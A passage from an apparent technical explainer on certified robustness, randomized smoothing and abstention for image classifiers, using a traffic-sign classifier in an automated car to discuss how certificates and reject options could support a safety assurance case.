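# Certified robustness and abstention in the safety assurance of image classifiers under attack

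## Attacks, certificates, abstention and assurance cases: the basic ideas

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures. They can be very accurate on ordinary pictures, but a person who knows the network can often make it return the wrong class by changing a picture so slightly that no viewer would notice. This is a safety problem in a car that reads speed limits with a camera, and a manufacturer who wants approval for the car has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

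Two techniques could contribute to that explanation. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the classifier's answer stays the same under every change to the picture up to a stated size. Abstention, or the reject option, lets the classifier return no answer and leave the decision to another part of the car. The explanation often takes the form of an assurance case (or safety case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

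### A traffic-sign classifier

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe how an automated car might read road signs. A video camera supplies frames. Software evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame. A detector then draws a box around every object, and a classifier labels the contents of each box. The labels go into a database of objects around the car, together with information from other sensors. A decision component uses this database to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

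The running example is the classifier in the middle of this chain. It receives a crop, the small piece of the frame that contains the sign, and returns a label such as "stop" or "30 mph". In this example, the crop is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, giving 3,072 numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The size is illustrative, but it matches the images in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of colour photographs in ten classes.

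Paterson and colleagues give two examples of dangerous confusions: a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign, and a stop sign with a give-way sign. Needless caution can also be dangerous. A car may cause an accident if it obeys a sign meant only for a motorway's exit lane and stops abruptly on the main carriageway.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier give a wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of defences, credits Biggio and colleagues with framing the search for such inputs as a minimisation problem, and Szegedy and colleagues with independently finding the same weakness in deep image classifiers and naming it. The harmful changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large, so a developer who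 tests the sign classifier with random camera noise will probably miss them.

Any guarantee needs an assumption about how much the attacker can change. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified defences, describes the usual assumption, which is that the attacker knows the network's structure and all its parameters but can move the input only a limited distance. That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε.

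The budget means nothing until one says how to measure distance. Suppose an attacker changes three pixel values from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.51, 0.22 and 0.78. The differences are 0.01, 0.02 and −0.02. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

√(0.01² + 0.02² + 0.02²) = √0.0009 = 0.03

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference, here 0.02. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 can make this change, while one with an ℓ2 budget of 0.02 cannot.

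The two measures differ much more on a full crop. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.141. An attacker who uses all of it on one of the 3,072 values can move that value by 36 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If the attacker spreads it evenly, each value moves by 0.141/√3,072, or about 0.0025, which is less than one step. So the budgets in the research literature are small, and a reader cannot tell what an ε covers without knowing its distance measure.

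### What a certificate proves

Write f for the classifier, x for a crop and f(x) for the label it returns. A certificate of radius r for x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,

where the double bars stand for the chosen distance. The certified radius of x is the distance up to which the certificate holds. Methods differ in how they find it: some bound how fast the network's scores can change, others take a vote over noisy copies of the image.

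The proof shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress. If the crop shows a stop sign and the classifier returns "give way", a certificate means that every nearby crop also gets the label "give way". In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports that one CIFAR-10 network had certificates for 46.12% of 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. Its certified accuracy, the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified, was 35.95%. By subtraction, about 10% of all the images had a certificate for a wrong label, which is more than a fifth of the certificates. This was a weak network, with a plain accuracy of 57.74%. For the best models at the same radius, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) cite a certified accuracy of 78.1% in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural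 Networks (Extended Version)*.

A program that issues certificates is sound if it never certifies an input that has a differently classified neighbour within the radius. It is complete if it fails to certify an input only when such a neighbour exists. Some methods are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Completeness requires deciding whether a differently classified neighbour exists within the radius, which is NP-complete for common networks, so in practice computing time can grow very rapidly with network size. Most practical certifiers are therefore incomplete and return "unknown" when their proof fails.

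A certificate can therefore fail either because the input is vulnerable or because the method is too loose to prove that it is not, as Li and colleagues point out. Murray's CIFAR-10 experiment allows a rough count of each. Attacks changed the label of at least 33.4% of the test images within the radius, and 46.12% had certificates. The remaining 20.5% were neither successfully attacked nor certified, so the attacks do not show that the whole uncertified share, 53.9%, is vulnerable.

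A certifier with a valid soundness proof can still issue false certificates, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers at every step. Murray searched for false certificates on ordinary test images and found none for three normally trained networks at their usual radii. He then altered the networks' weights so that the rounding errors grew enormously while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, he found nearby images that refuted 370 certificates, 7.9% of the total, from a certifier with a machine-checked proof of soundness in exact arithmetic.

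Murray's own check, which accounts for rounding, rejected all of these, but it also lowered the certified share. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, that share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, or to 32.95% with extra measurements before deployment. The loss was far smaller on the other five networks. A certified accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which arithmetic the proof covers.

### Certifying before deployment and on the road

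In offline certification, developers compute certificates on a test set before deployment to estimate how often certificates hold. They have the true labels, so they can count how many certified answers are right. In run-time certification, the car computes a certificate for each crop it receives in operation and abstains when it finds none. It has no true label for the crop, so it cannot tell whether a certified answer is right.

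An offline figure of, say, 92% describes a set of images and does not show whether the sign 50 metres ahead belongs to the 92% or to the rest. A run-time certificate applies to the crop of that sign that reached the classifier, which an attacker may already have altered.

Run-time use also imposes a deadline. Tobler and colleagues compute bounds on the network's sensitivity once, after training, and then check each output against them in about 8 milliseconds. They quote median times between 10 milliseconds and 7.3 seconds for other methods on networks of comparable size. A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers one every 33 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 100 metres in 7.3 seconds. The slowest of these methods could still supply test-set evidence, but would be too slow to use in a moving car.

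### Abstention, coverage and the fallback

The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer is much older than deep learning. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces it to Chow, who worked out the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the relevant probabilities are known. Later researchers extended the theory to classifiers that learn from data, where those probabilities are unknown.

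The classifier usually computes a confidence score and abstains when the score falls below a threshold. Two numbers describe its behaviour. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Learn then Test* (2021) writes selective error as a conditional probability, the chance that the label is wrong given that the classifier returned one. The counts below are invented and describe the sign classifier on 1,000 crops.

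| | Never abstains | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, right | 950 | 891 | 697 |
| Answered, wrong | 50 | 9 | 3 |
| Abstained | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Coverage | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| Selective error | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

The moderate threshold removes 41 wrong answers and 59 right ones. The strict threshold removes only 6 more wrong answers but another 194 right ones. Selective error alone does not show how many right answers a threshold removes, so it is of little use without the coverage at which the developer measured it. It does reflect the rate of errors that nothing in the classifier's output would reveal, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls "silent" failures.

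A certificate can replace the confidence score. If Murray's CIFAR-10 network abstained on every image without a certificate, the figures above imply a coverage of 46% and a selective error of 22% on natural images, compared with an error of 42% without abstention. That is about half the error, but still far too high for a car.

When the classifier abstains, the car still has to act, and what it does is called the fallback. It might take the speed limit from a stored map, slow down, or ask the driver. Each can go wrong. The map may not include yesterday's roadworks, and the driver behind may not expect a sudden drop in speed. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, observe that with increasing autonomy a handover to a human is often impossible, and that in emergency braking the time available is well below human reaction time. Emergency braking at the wrong moment can also cause severe harm.

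Suppose the fallback leads to a wrong speed in 5% of the cases it receives (again an invented figure). As the table shows, the car then chooses the wrong speed 14 times in 1,000 under the moderate threshold, 9 times through the classifier and 5 through the fallback. Under the strict threshold it does so 18 times, because 300 abstentions now lead to 15 fallback errors. The strict threshold lowers the classifier's selective error but makes the car choose wrongly more often, because the safety of abstaining depends on the action that follows.

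### An assurance case in miniature

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide an assurance case into claims, arguments and evidence in their safety-case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is the factual material the case is based on, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A claim made without justification is an assumption.

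For the sign classifier, a small case might run like this (the numbers are illustrations):

- **Claim.** For at least 90% of the sign crops that the car will meet on the specified roads, the classifier's label is right and stays the same under any change of ℓ2 size up to 0.141.
- **Evidence.** On 10,000 test crops, the certified accuracy at that radius was 92%.
- **Argument.** The developers drew the test crops from the same roads and conditions in which the car will drive. The certifier is sound, so the true share of correct and stable answers on the test crops is at least 92%. The sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, which leaves room for a claim of 90%.

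A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence. Tobler and colleagues found a real defeater for this kind of assurance case when they examined an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. A programming error made the certifier greatly underestimate the sensitivity of networks with very small weights. To demonstrate this, Tobler and colleagues took a handwritten-digit network that had no robust training and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which left its real sensitivity essentially unchanged. The faulty certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

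Discovering such an error would undercut the argument above, because it removes the reason for believing the 92% without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the claim is false. Tobler and colleagues also had a rebutting defeater, because they found adversarial examples within the radius for 8,682 of the images the program had certified. The test set held 10,000 images, so the true figure could not have exceeded about 13%.

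Bloomfield and colleagues ask that each piece of evidence bear directly on the claim and that there be reason to trust it. For certified accuracy, we must also have reason to trust the certifier's code, the arithmetic and the choice of test images.

### From the classifier to the car

Even a flawless version of this case would establish a property of only one component, but a regulator wants to know about the whole vehicle. Paterson and colleagues insist that a safety claim about a machine-learning component can only be made in the context of the system it belongs to, its role in that system, its environment and the hazards present.

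*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap between detector performance and vehicle safety with two sample claims from the templates of Bloomfield and colleagues. One is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The other is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The templates do not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

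The step is difficult because errors vary widely in their consequences. A detector that misses a nearby vehicle may cause a crash, while missing a distant one may be harmless. A single bad frame also doesn't usually cause a crash. Salay and colleagues therefore start from each hazard and identify the sequences of perception errors that would cause it. They then bound how often the dangerous driving situation occurs, how often those sequences of errors occur, and how often a crash results.

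Applying their approach to the 30 mph sign would require at least three more pieces of information: how often the car meets a sign that someone has tampered with, how many successive crops the classifier has to misread before the car speeds up, and whether the map or another sensor would stop it from doing so. Certified accuracy on single crops is relevant to the second, but only for changes within the budget. The abstention rate is relevant to how often the car depends on its fallback. This leaves open which claims about the classifier or the car a certified radius or an abstention rate could support.

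## Randomized smoothing: a classifier that abstains when its vote is unclear

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier into one that can issue certificates. For each crop, the car runs the classifier on many copies, each with different random noise, and takes the label with the most votes. A clear majority yields a certified radius and an unclear vote leads to abstention, so one set of votes supplies both kinds of evidence. Earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees for such votes. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest radius that the votes alone can justify and gave algorithms that later work still uses.

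### From votes to a radius

Call the existing network the base classifier, f. The noise η adds an independent random number to each of the crop's 3,072 values, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f would give most often over all possible draws:

g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest.

The certificate applies to g. A car that ran f once on each crop could not use it.

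The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 3,072-value crop has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, while the certified radii below are all under 2. A small shift of the crop hardly changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the shift can change the votes only slightly.

To find out how much, suppose that a share p of the noisy copies of x receive the label "stop", and that an attacker moves x by an ℓ2 distance d. Many different networks could have produced the share p. Cohen and colleagues show that the share falls fastest for a network that separates "stop" from everything else by a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. In that worst case the share after the move is

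Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. "Stop" keeps its majority while this share exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A move of 0.5 leaves "stop" with at least 61% of the votes. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so "stop" is no longer guaranteed to win.

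The proof works for any f, whatever its size or internal structure. This made smoothing the first certified defence to work on full-resolution ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. One smoothed ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of the test images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. No larger radius can be certified from the vote share alone, because beyond it some network with the same vote share would change its answer. The actual network may be much more robust. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that never changes its answer but receives a certified radius close to zero.

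The proof assumes nothing about f, so even a useless classifier can receive certificates for every input. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that always favours the same class with probability 0.75.

A useful f has to recognise signs through heavy noise, which a network trained on clean pictures usually cannot do. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy pictures. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, as their CIFAR-10 results show:

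| Noise σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% |

A developer has to choose σ for a particular radius. For the budget of 0.141, a σ of 1.00 would lower accuracy by 30 points in exchange for large radii that the claim doesn't require.

### Two procedures, two meanings of "abstain"

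No one can compute the share p exactly for a neural network, so a program has to estimate it from a finite number of copies. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for prediction and another for certification, and the two can abstain for different reasons.

The prediction procedure, PREDICT, returns only a label. It counts the votes from n noisy copies of the image and compares the two leading labels. If a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven with probability at most α, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains, which means that the sample does not settle which label g would return. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and votes for only two labels, the smallest lead that avoids abstention is 67 to 33. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

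The certification procedure, CERTIFY, returns a label and a radius, or abstains. It first selects a likely leading label from a small sample, 100 copies in the experiments. It then draws a fresh sample, usually of 100,000 copies, and computes a lower confidence bound on that label's share of the votes. Using the same votes to choose the label and measure its share would bias the estimate upwards. If the bound exceeds one half, CERTIFY substitutes it for p in the radius formula. Otherwise, it abstains because it could not show a majority.

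The two procedures can give different results for the same votes. Suppose 40 of 100 copies are classified as "stop" and five other labels get 12 votes each. PREDICT returns "stop", because 40 to 12 is a clear lead. CERTIFY abstains, because 40% is not a majority. A car that requires a minimum radius also abstains when CERTIFY returns a smaller one. For a radius of 0.141 at σ = 0.5, the lower bound has to reach 0.611.

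An abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the procedure and the number of copies. The rates that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet come from PREDICT, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The last column here follows from the others:

| Copies | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 29% |
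| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 30% |

Voting over more noisy copies of each image settled more of the close votes and reduced abstention from 12% to 1%. Of the 11 percentage points that became answers, 4 were right and 7 were wrong. Close votes were evidently a sign of difficult images, so the abstention rule, though meant only to guard against sampling error, also had the small effect of preventing some mistakes.

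A developer could run CERTIFY offline, where there is more time, and PREDICT in the car. The offline results would show how often g's label is right and stable on the test images. PREDICT would return g's label or abstain, except with probability at most α. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change g's label, but can bring the vote close to a tie and make PREDICT abstain often, as Cohen and colleagues warn. A later section covers such attacks.

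### How the number of copies limits the radius

The lower confidence bound is always below the observed share, and the gap is wide for small samples. If the classifier labels 90 of 100 copies "stop" and α is 0.001, the bound is about 0.775 and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38. With 900 of 1,000, the bound rises to 0.867 and the radius to 0.56. The radius would reach the 0.64 calculated earlier only with an unlimited sample.

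Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt. If the true share is p, all n copies agree with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p at which this probability equals α, which is α^(1/n). The largest radius that n copies can ever certify is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
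| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many copies multiplies the limit by only about two and a half. The limit explains a sudden drop in the published results. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at 2.0. Certifying an image at 2.0 would have taken more than 200,000 copies in complete agreement, however robust the classifier was on that image. The zero in the CIFAR-10 table above, for σ = 0.25 at a radius of 1.0, has the same cause.

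Image size complicates comparisons too. Cohen and colleagues prove that averaging each block of four pixels in a 64 by 64 crop and passing the result to a smoothed 32 by 32 classifier doubles the certified radius. The protection against a uniform change in brightness stays the same, because the larger crop has four times as many values and shifting them all by the same amount therefore gives twice the ℓ2 length. A radius of 0.5 is thus a weaker result on a large photograph than on a small crop.

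### The error allowed per call

Each call to CERTIFY has a probability of at most α of returning a false certificate, meaning a label and radius that do not hold for g. If the car certifies one crop from each of 30 frames a second, it makes 108,000 calls an hour, so with α = 0.001 it could get up to 108 false certificates an hour on average.

A false certificate can still come with a correct label, and it does harm only if an attacker has altered the crop or the label was wrong anyway. But a safety argument that treats every certificate as a proof has to account for the 108 false ones. They are easy to overlook because "99.9% confidence" applies to each call, and the number of calls grows quickly.

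Reducing α has little effect on the largest possible radius when the sample is large. For σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, an α of 10⁻⁸, which permits about one false certificate in 900 hours, lowers that radius from 1.23 to 1.05. With 100 copies the drop is larger, from 0.75 to 0.48. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet depended little on α.

The same error affects certified accuracy measured offline. With α = 0.001, an average of up to 10 in 10,000 test images can receive false certificates. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the observed certified accuracy into a lower bound on the true one. The correction made almost no difference on a sample of 500 ImageNet images.

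The limit α also holds only if the attacker cannot predict the noise. If the car used the same noise for every crop, an attacker who knew it could search for an altered sign that the classifier mislabels under that noise. The software therefore has to draw fresh noise after the camera records each frame.

### How rounding can break the guarantee

The proof of the radius also assumes exact arithmetic. A computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and a noise value, and the rounded sum can retain a trace of the original pixel.

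This happens, for example, in an invented arithmetic with three significant digits (single-precision numbers have about seven). Suppose a pixel is 0.0523 in the original crop and 0.0524 in the attacker's version. Adding noise of −0.120 to the original gives −0.0677. The altered pixel would need noise of −0.1201 to reach the same value, but that number has four significant digits, so the noise can never take it. A noisy value of −0.0677 must therefore have come from the original crop.

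The radius formula relies on the noise distributions around two nearby crops overlapping almost completely, as they do in exact arithmetic. With rounding, a network that used the last digits could vote "stop" on nearly all noisy copies of one crop and "give way" on nearly all noisy copies of the other, despite the certificate. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, and Murray's false certificates, which were of a different kind, also appeared only in networks he had altered. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every network, so rounding still invalidates it.

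One repair is to add the noise in whole brightness steps, which image files already use. If the program rounds each noise value to a whole step and adds it before converting anything to floating point, the addition is exact. Because each pixel is already a whole step, rounding the noise before adding it gives the same result as rounding the noisy picture. The radius formula still applies because that rounding can count as the first operation inside f, and the theorem holds for any f. The sign classifier would have to convert its resized crops back to whole steps before adding noise, and the certificate would cover only altered crops that also consist of whole steps.

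Rounding inside the network does not invalidate a smoothing certificate, because a network with rounding errors is still a function from pictures to labels. Rounding does affect certificates that bound how fast a network's scores can change, so Murray's check has to allow for it. The remaining numerical risks for smoothing are in the random number generator, which has to produce the right noise distribution, and in the calculation of the confidence bound and Φ⁻¹, which should round downwards.

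### The cost of voting in a moving car

In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, CERTIFY took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 copies. PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies and 15 seconds with 10,000.

The CIFAR-10 figure is 0.15 milliseconds per copy, so the 33 milliseconds between two frames allow about 220 copies of one crop. To certify a radius of 0.141 with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, "stop" would need about 157 of the 220 votes, or 71%. With 100,000 copies, it would need only 62%. If "stop" got 65% of the votes, the crop would be certified in the offline test, but the car would abstain on the road. An offline certified accuracy based on 100,000 copies therefore overstates how often a car using 220 copies can certify its answers, so the test should use the same number of copies as the car.

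Cullen and colleagues note that faster hardware helps, since the copies are independent and many processors can work on them at once. Small on-board computers have little capacity for such parallel work. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say that tight bounds usually require 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network per input. They review earlier remedies, including methods that adapt the number of copies to each image and a learned model that predicts the vote counts but provides no formal guarantee.

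Lin and colleagues' method replaces most of the passes through the network with a calculation. It runs the network once on the clean image, approximates all but the last layer by a linear function near that image, and works out how noise would spread the scores. It then draws its random votes from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. Lin and colleagues report that certification takes nearly ten times less computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with speed-ups of up to 494 times on two small devices, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4.

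They also offer a theoretical justification for the resulting certificates, which an assessor would have to examine closely. The votes here come from an approximation of the network, and the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling, not the error from the approximation. Standard smoothing uses the network's own votes, so sampling is the only source of error apart from rounding. The linear step is meant for small disturbances, but the noise on a 32 by 32 crop at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28.

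*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses smoothing to hide details of a user's query and reports the same trade-off between computation and quality. At a fixed noise level, more copies improved both privacy and accuracy but required more computation per query.

### Proxy certificates and the move to an average guarantee

Another way to save time is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a quick test called a proxy. In the main version, the label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies. The network then scores one more noisy copy, and the proxy approves the label if its score on that copy exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the classifier abstains.

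The developers set the threshold using a few hundred unlabelled images from the conditions of use. They run the full smoothing certificate once on each image. Only images without a certificate can lead to a false approval, so the developers choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves noisy copies of those images. To allow for attacks, they aim for a lower rate of such approvals than they promise, and calculate it with the formula from the start of the section. For a promised rate of 5%, a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%.

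Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet with these settings and a standard network, ResNet-50. Smoothing used 2,000 passes per image, 50 for the label and 1,950 for the certificate. It certified 70.06% of the images (the certified ratio), and its certified accuracy was 56.08%. The proxy used 51 passes per image, approved 56.11% of the images and had a certified accuracy of 48.53%. It therefore used about 39 times fewer passes than smoothing, but its coverage was 14 percentage points lower and its certified accuracy about 8 points lower. By subtraction, smoothing certified a wrong label for 14% of all the images, and the proxy approved a wrong label for 7.6%.

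The proxy can also serve as a filter, so that the full certificate runs only on images the proxy rejects. This raised the certified ratio to 72.35%, slightly above that of smoothing alone, because the proxy wrongly approved some images. The reported average was 829 passes per image, a 2.4-fold reduction. That average is based on a rejection rate of 39.9%, but the proxy's certified ratio of 56.11% implies a rate of 43.9%, which would raise the average to about 907 passes.

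The proxy does worse at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5 it approved 29% of the images, against 55% for smoothing, and at 0.75 it approved none. Some deterministic certificates also need only one pass and keep the stronger guarantee. The best in the comparison, from a 2026 network called LipNeXt, had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at about the same radius of 0.14. The proxy's figure was about 7 points higher, but the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

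In exchange for this saving, the proxy loses the guarantee for individual images. Smoothing's guarantee is pointwise, meaning that for each image, however unusual, the probability of a false certificate is at most α over the draw of the noise. The proxy has only a marginal guarantee: for any attack within the radius, the probability that the label has changed and the proxy still approves it is at most 5%, averaged over future images, possible calibration sets and the noise. If someone attacked all 108,000 crops that the car reads in an hour, this bound would allow an average of up to 5,400 false approvals, compared with 108 false certificates for smoothing at α = 0.001.

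The 5% is also a share of all images, including those on which the classifier abstains. Since the proxy approved only 56% of the ImageNet images, a rate of 5% would be almost 9% of the approved ones. The measured rate was 2.29% of all images, or about 4% of those approved.

An average rate of false approvals can hide large differences between classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured these differences on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, counting an approval as false if smoothing would not have certified the image. False approvals made up 6% of all approvals, but 3.8% for ships and 12% for cats and deer. The rate also varies with the choice of calibration images. Over 500 random sets of 500 images each, false approvals averaged 2.80% of all images, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so some sets exceeded the target of 2.97%.

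The most serious problem for the sign classifier is that an attacker can choose which signs to alter. The marginal guarantee assumes that the images, before alteration, follow the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker who alters only the kind of sign on which the proxy is least reliable violates that assumption while staying within the perturbation budget. Setting a separate threshold for each class would help, but it requires more calibration images, and the attacker could still pick out poorly lit or partly hidden signs within a class. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for uses that can tolerate a bounded error rate, such as checking large datasets, monitoring, and deciding when to run the full certificate.

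## Accepting only certified inputs at run time: what the guarantee says

An attacker chooses which signs to alter, so a car needs a guarantee that holds for each image crop it receives, not only on average. Certifying inputs at run time can provide one. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, traces the idea of rejecting uncertified inputs to a 2018 paper by Wong and Kolter.

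In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) list three things that people mean by a "certified defence": accepting only certified inputs at run time, training a network to limit its worst-case loss, and measuring certified accuracy on a test set.

### The acceptance rule

Let x be the crop that the classifier would have received if nobody had interfered, and x′ the crop that it does receive. Write R(x′) for the radius that the certifier computes for x′. The rule is:

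answer f(x′) if R(x′) ≥ ε; otherwise abstain.

The car receives only x′, so it cannot check whether x′ differs from the untouched crop x. Suppose that an attacker moved x by at most ε and that the car accepts x′. The certificate covers every image within R(x′) of x′, and R(x′) is at least ε. It therefore covers x, so f(x) = f(x′), and the accepted answer is the one the classifier would have given without the attack.

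The proof assumes that the distance from x to x′ equals the distance from x′ to x, which is true of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. Some attacks, however, work in only one direction. If an attacker can only darken pixels, the certificate for x′ has to cover lightening in order to reach x. Zargarbashi and colleagues make the same point about text, where the certificate has to cover deletions if the attacker inserts words.

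The proof does not depend on how the attacker found x′ or how common such signs are, so it holds for an attacker who knows every weight in the network, for kinds of sign missing from the test set, and for attacks not yet invented. With smoothing, f is the smoothed classifier, and each certificate has a small probability of being false.

The accepted answer agrees with the clean answer, which may itself be wrong, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose that ε is 0.141 and that the classifier reads a faded 30 mph sign as "60 mph", with a radius of 0.05. Without an attack, the radius is below ε, so the car abstains and takes the limit from its map. An attacker could move the crop by 0.10, further into the region that the classifier labels "60 mph", which would raise the radius to 0.15 and make the car accept "60 mph". This is consistent with the proof because the label has not changed, but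 the attack has stopped the car from using its fallback.

### When an attacker cannot force abstention

An attacker who cannot change an accepted label may still be able to make the car abstain by removing the certificate. A certified radius of 2ε around the clean image usually prevents this.

Suppose that every image within 2ε of x has the same label. Any image within ε of x′ is within 2ε of x, because the attacker moved x by at most ε. It therefore has that label too, and the answer is in fact stable within ε of x′. A complete certifier will find this out and accept x′. An incomplete one might not, and the car cannot use the certificate for x because it doesn't have x. A sufficient condition is that the computed radius shrinks no faster than the image moves:

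R(x′) ≥ R(x) − ‖x′ − x‖.

If R(x) is at least 2ε and the attack moves x to x′ by a distance of at most ε, then R(x′) is at least ε and the car accepts x′. By the earlier proof, it gives x′ the same label as x.

A certifier that computes exact radii meets the condition, because if all images within R(x) of x share a label, so do all images within R(x) − ‖x′ − x‖ of x′.

Smoothing meets this requirement when the program knows the vote shares exactly. In the worst case, moving the input a distance d lowers the winning class's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reduces the certified radius from σΦ⁻¹(p) to σΦ⁻¹(p) − d. With σ = 0.5 and an attack budget of 0.141, a radius of twice the budget (0.282) requires a share of 71.4%. An attack within the budget can lower that share to 61.1% at worst, which still gives a radius of 0.141.

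An estimated share must exceed the required minimum by a margin. At a true share of 61.1%, the car with 220 noisy copies would get 134 votes on average, well short of the 157 it needs, and would almost always abstain.

Certifiers based on a Lipschitz bound also meet the condition if they use the same bound everywhere. Let m(x) be the lead of the top score over the next one, and let L be the most that the difference between any two scores can change per unit of distance. The certified radius is m(x)/L. Moving the input a distance d reduces the lead by at most Ld, and so reduces the radius by at most d. For example, a lead of 3.0 with L = 10 gives a radius of 0.30. After a move of 0.141, the lead is at least 1.59 and the radius at least 0.159. A method that calculates a separate L around each image may not meet the condition.

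Other incomplete certifiers can fail the condition. In Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, the certifiers under attack are linear ones such as CROWN and DeepPoly. These enclose each layer's outputs between linear upper and lower bounds, which they work out afresh for every input. An invented example with a single input number t shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the top label leads its rival by

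max(0, t) − 0.2t + 0.5.

The lead never falls below 0.5, so the label never changes. The certifier cannot handle the bend in max(0, t) directly, so it replaces the function with a straight line that never goes above it. One common rule is to use the line t if the range of possible values of t extends further above zero than below, and the line 0 otherwise.

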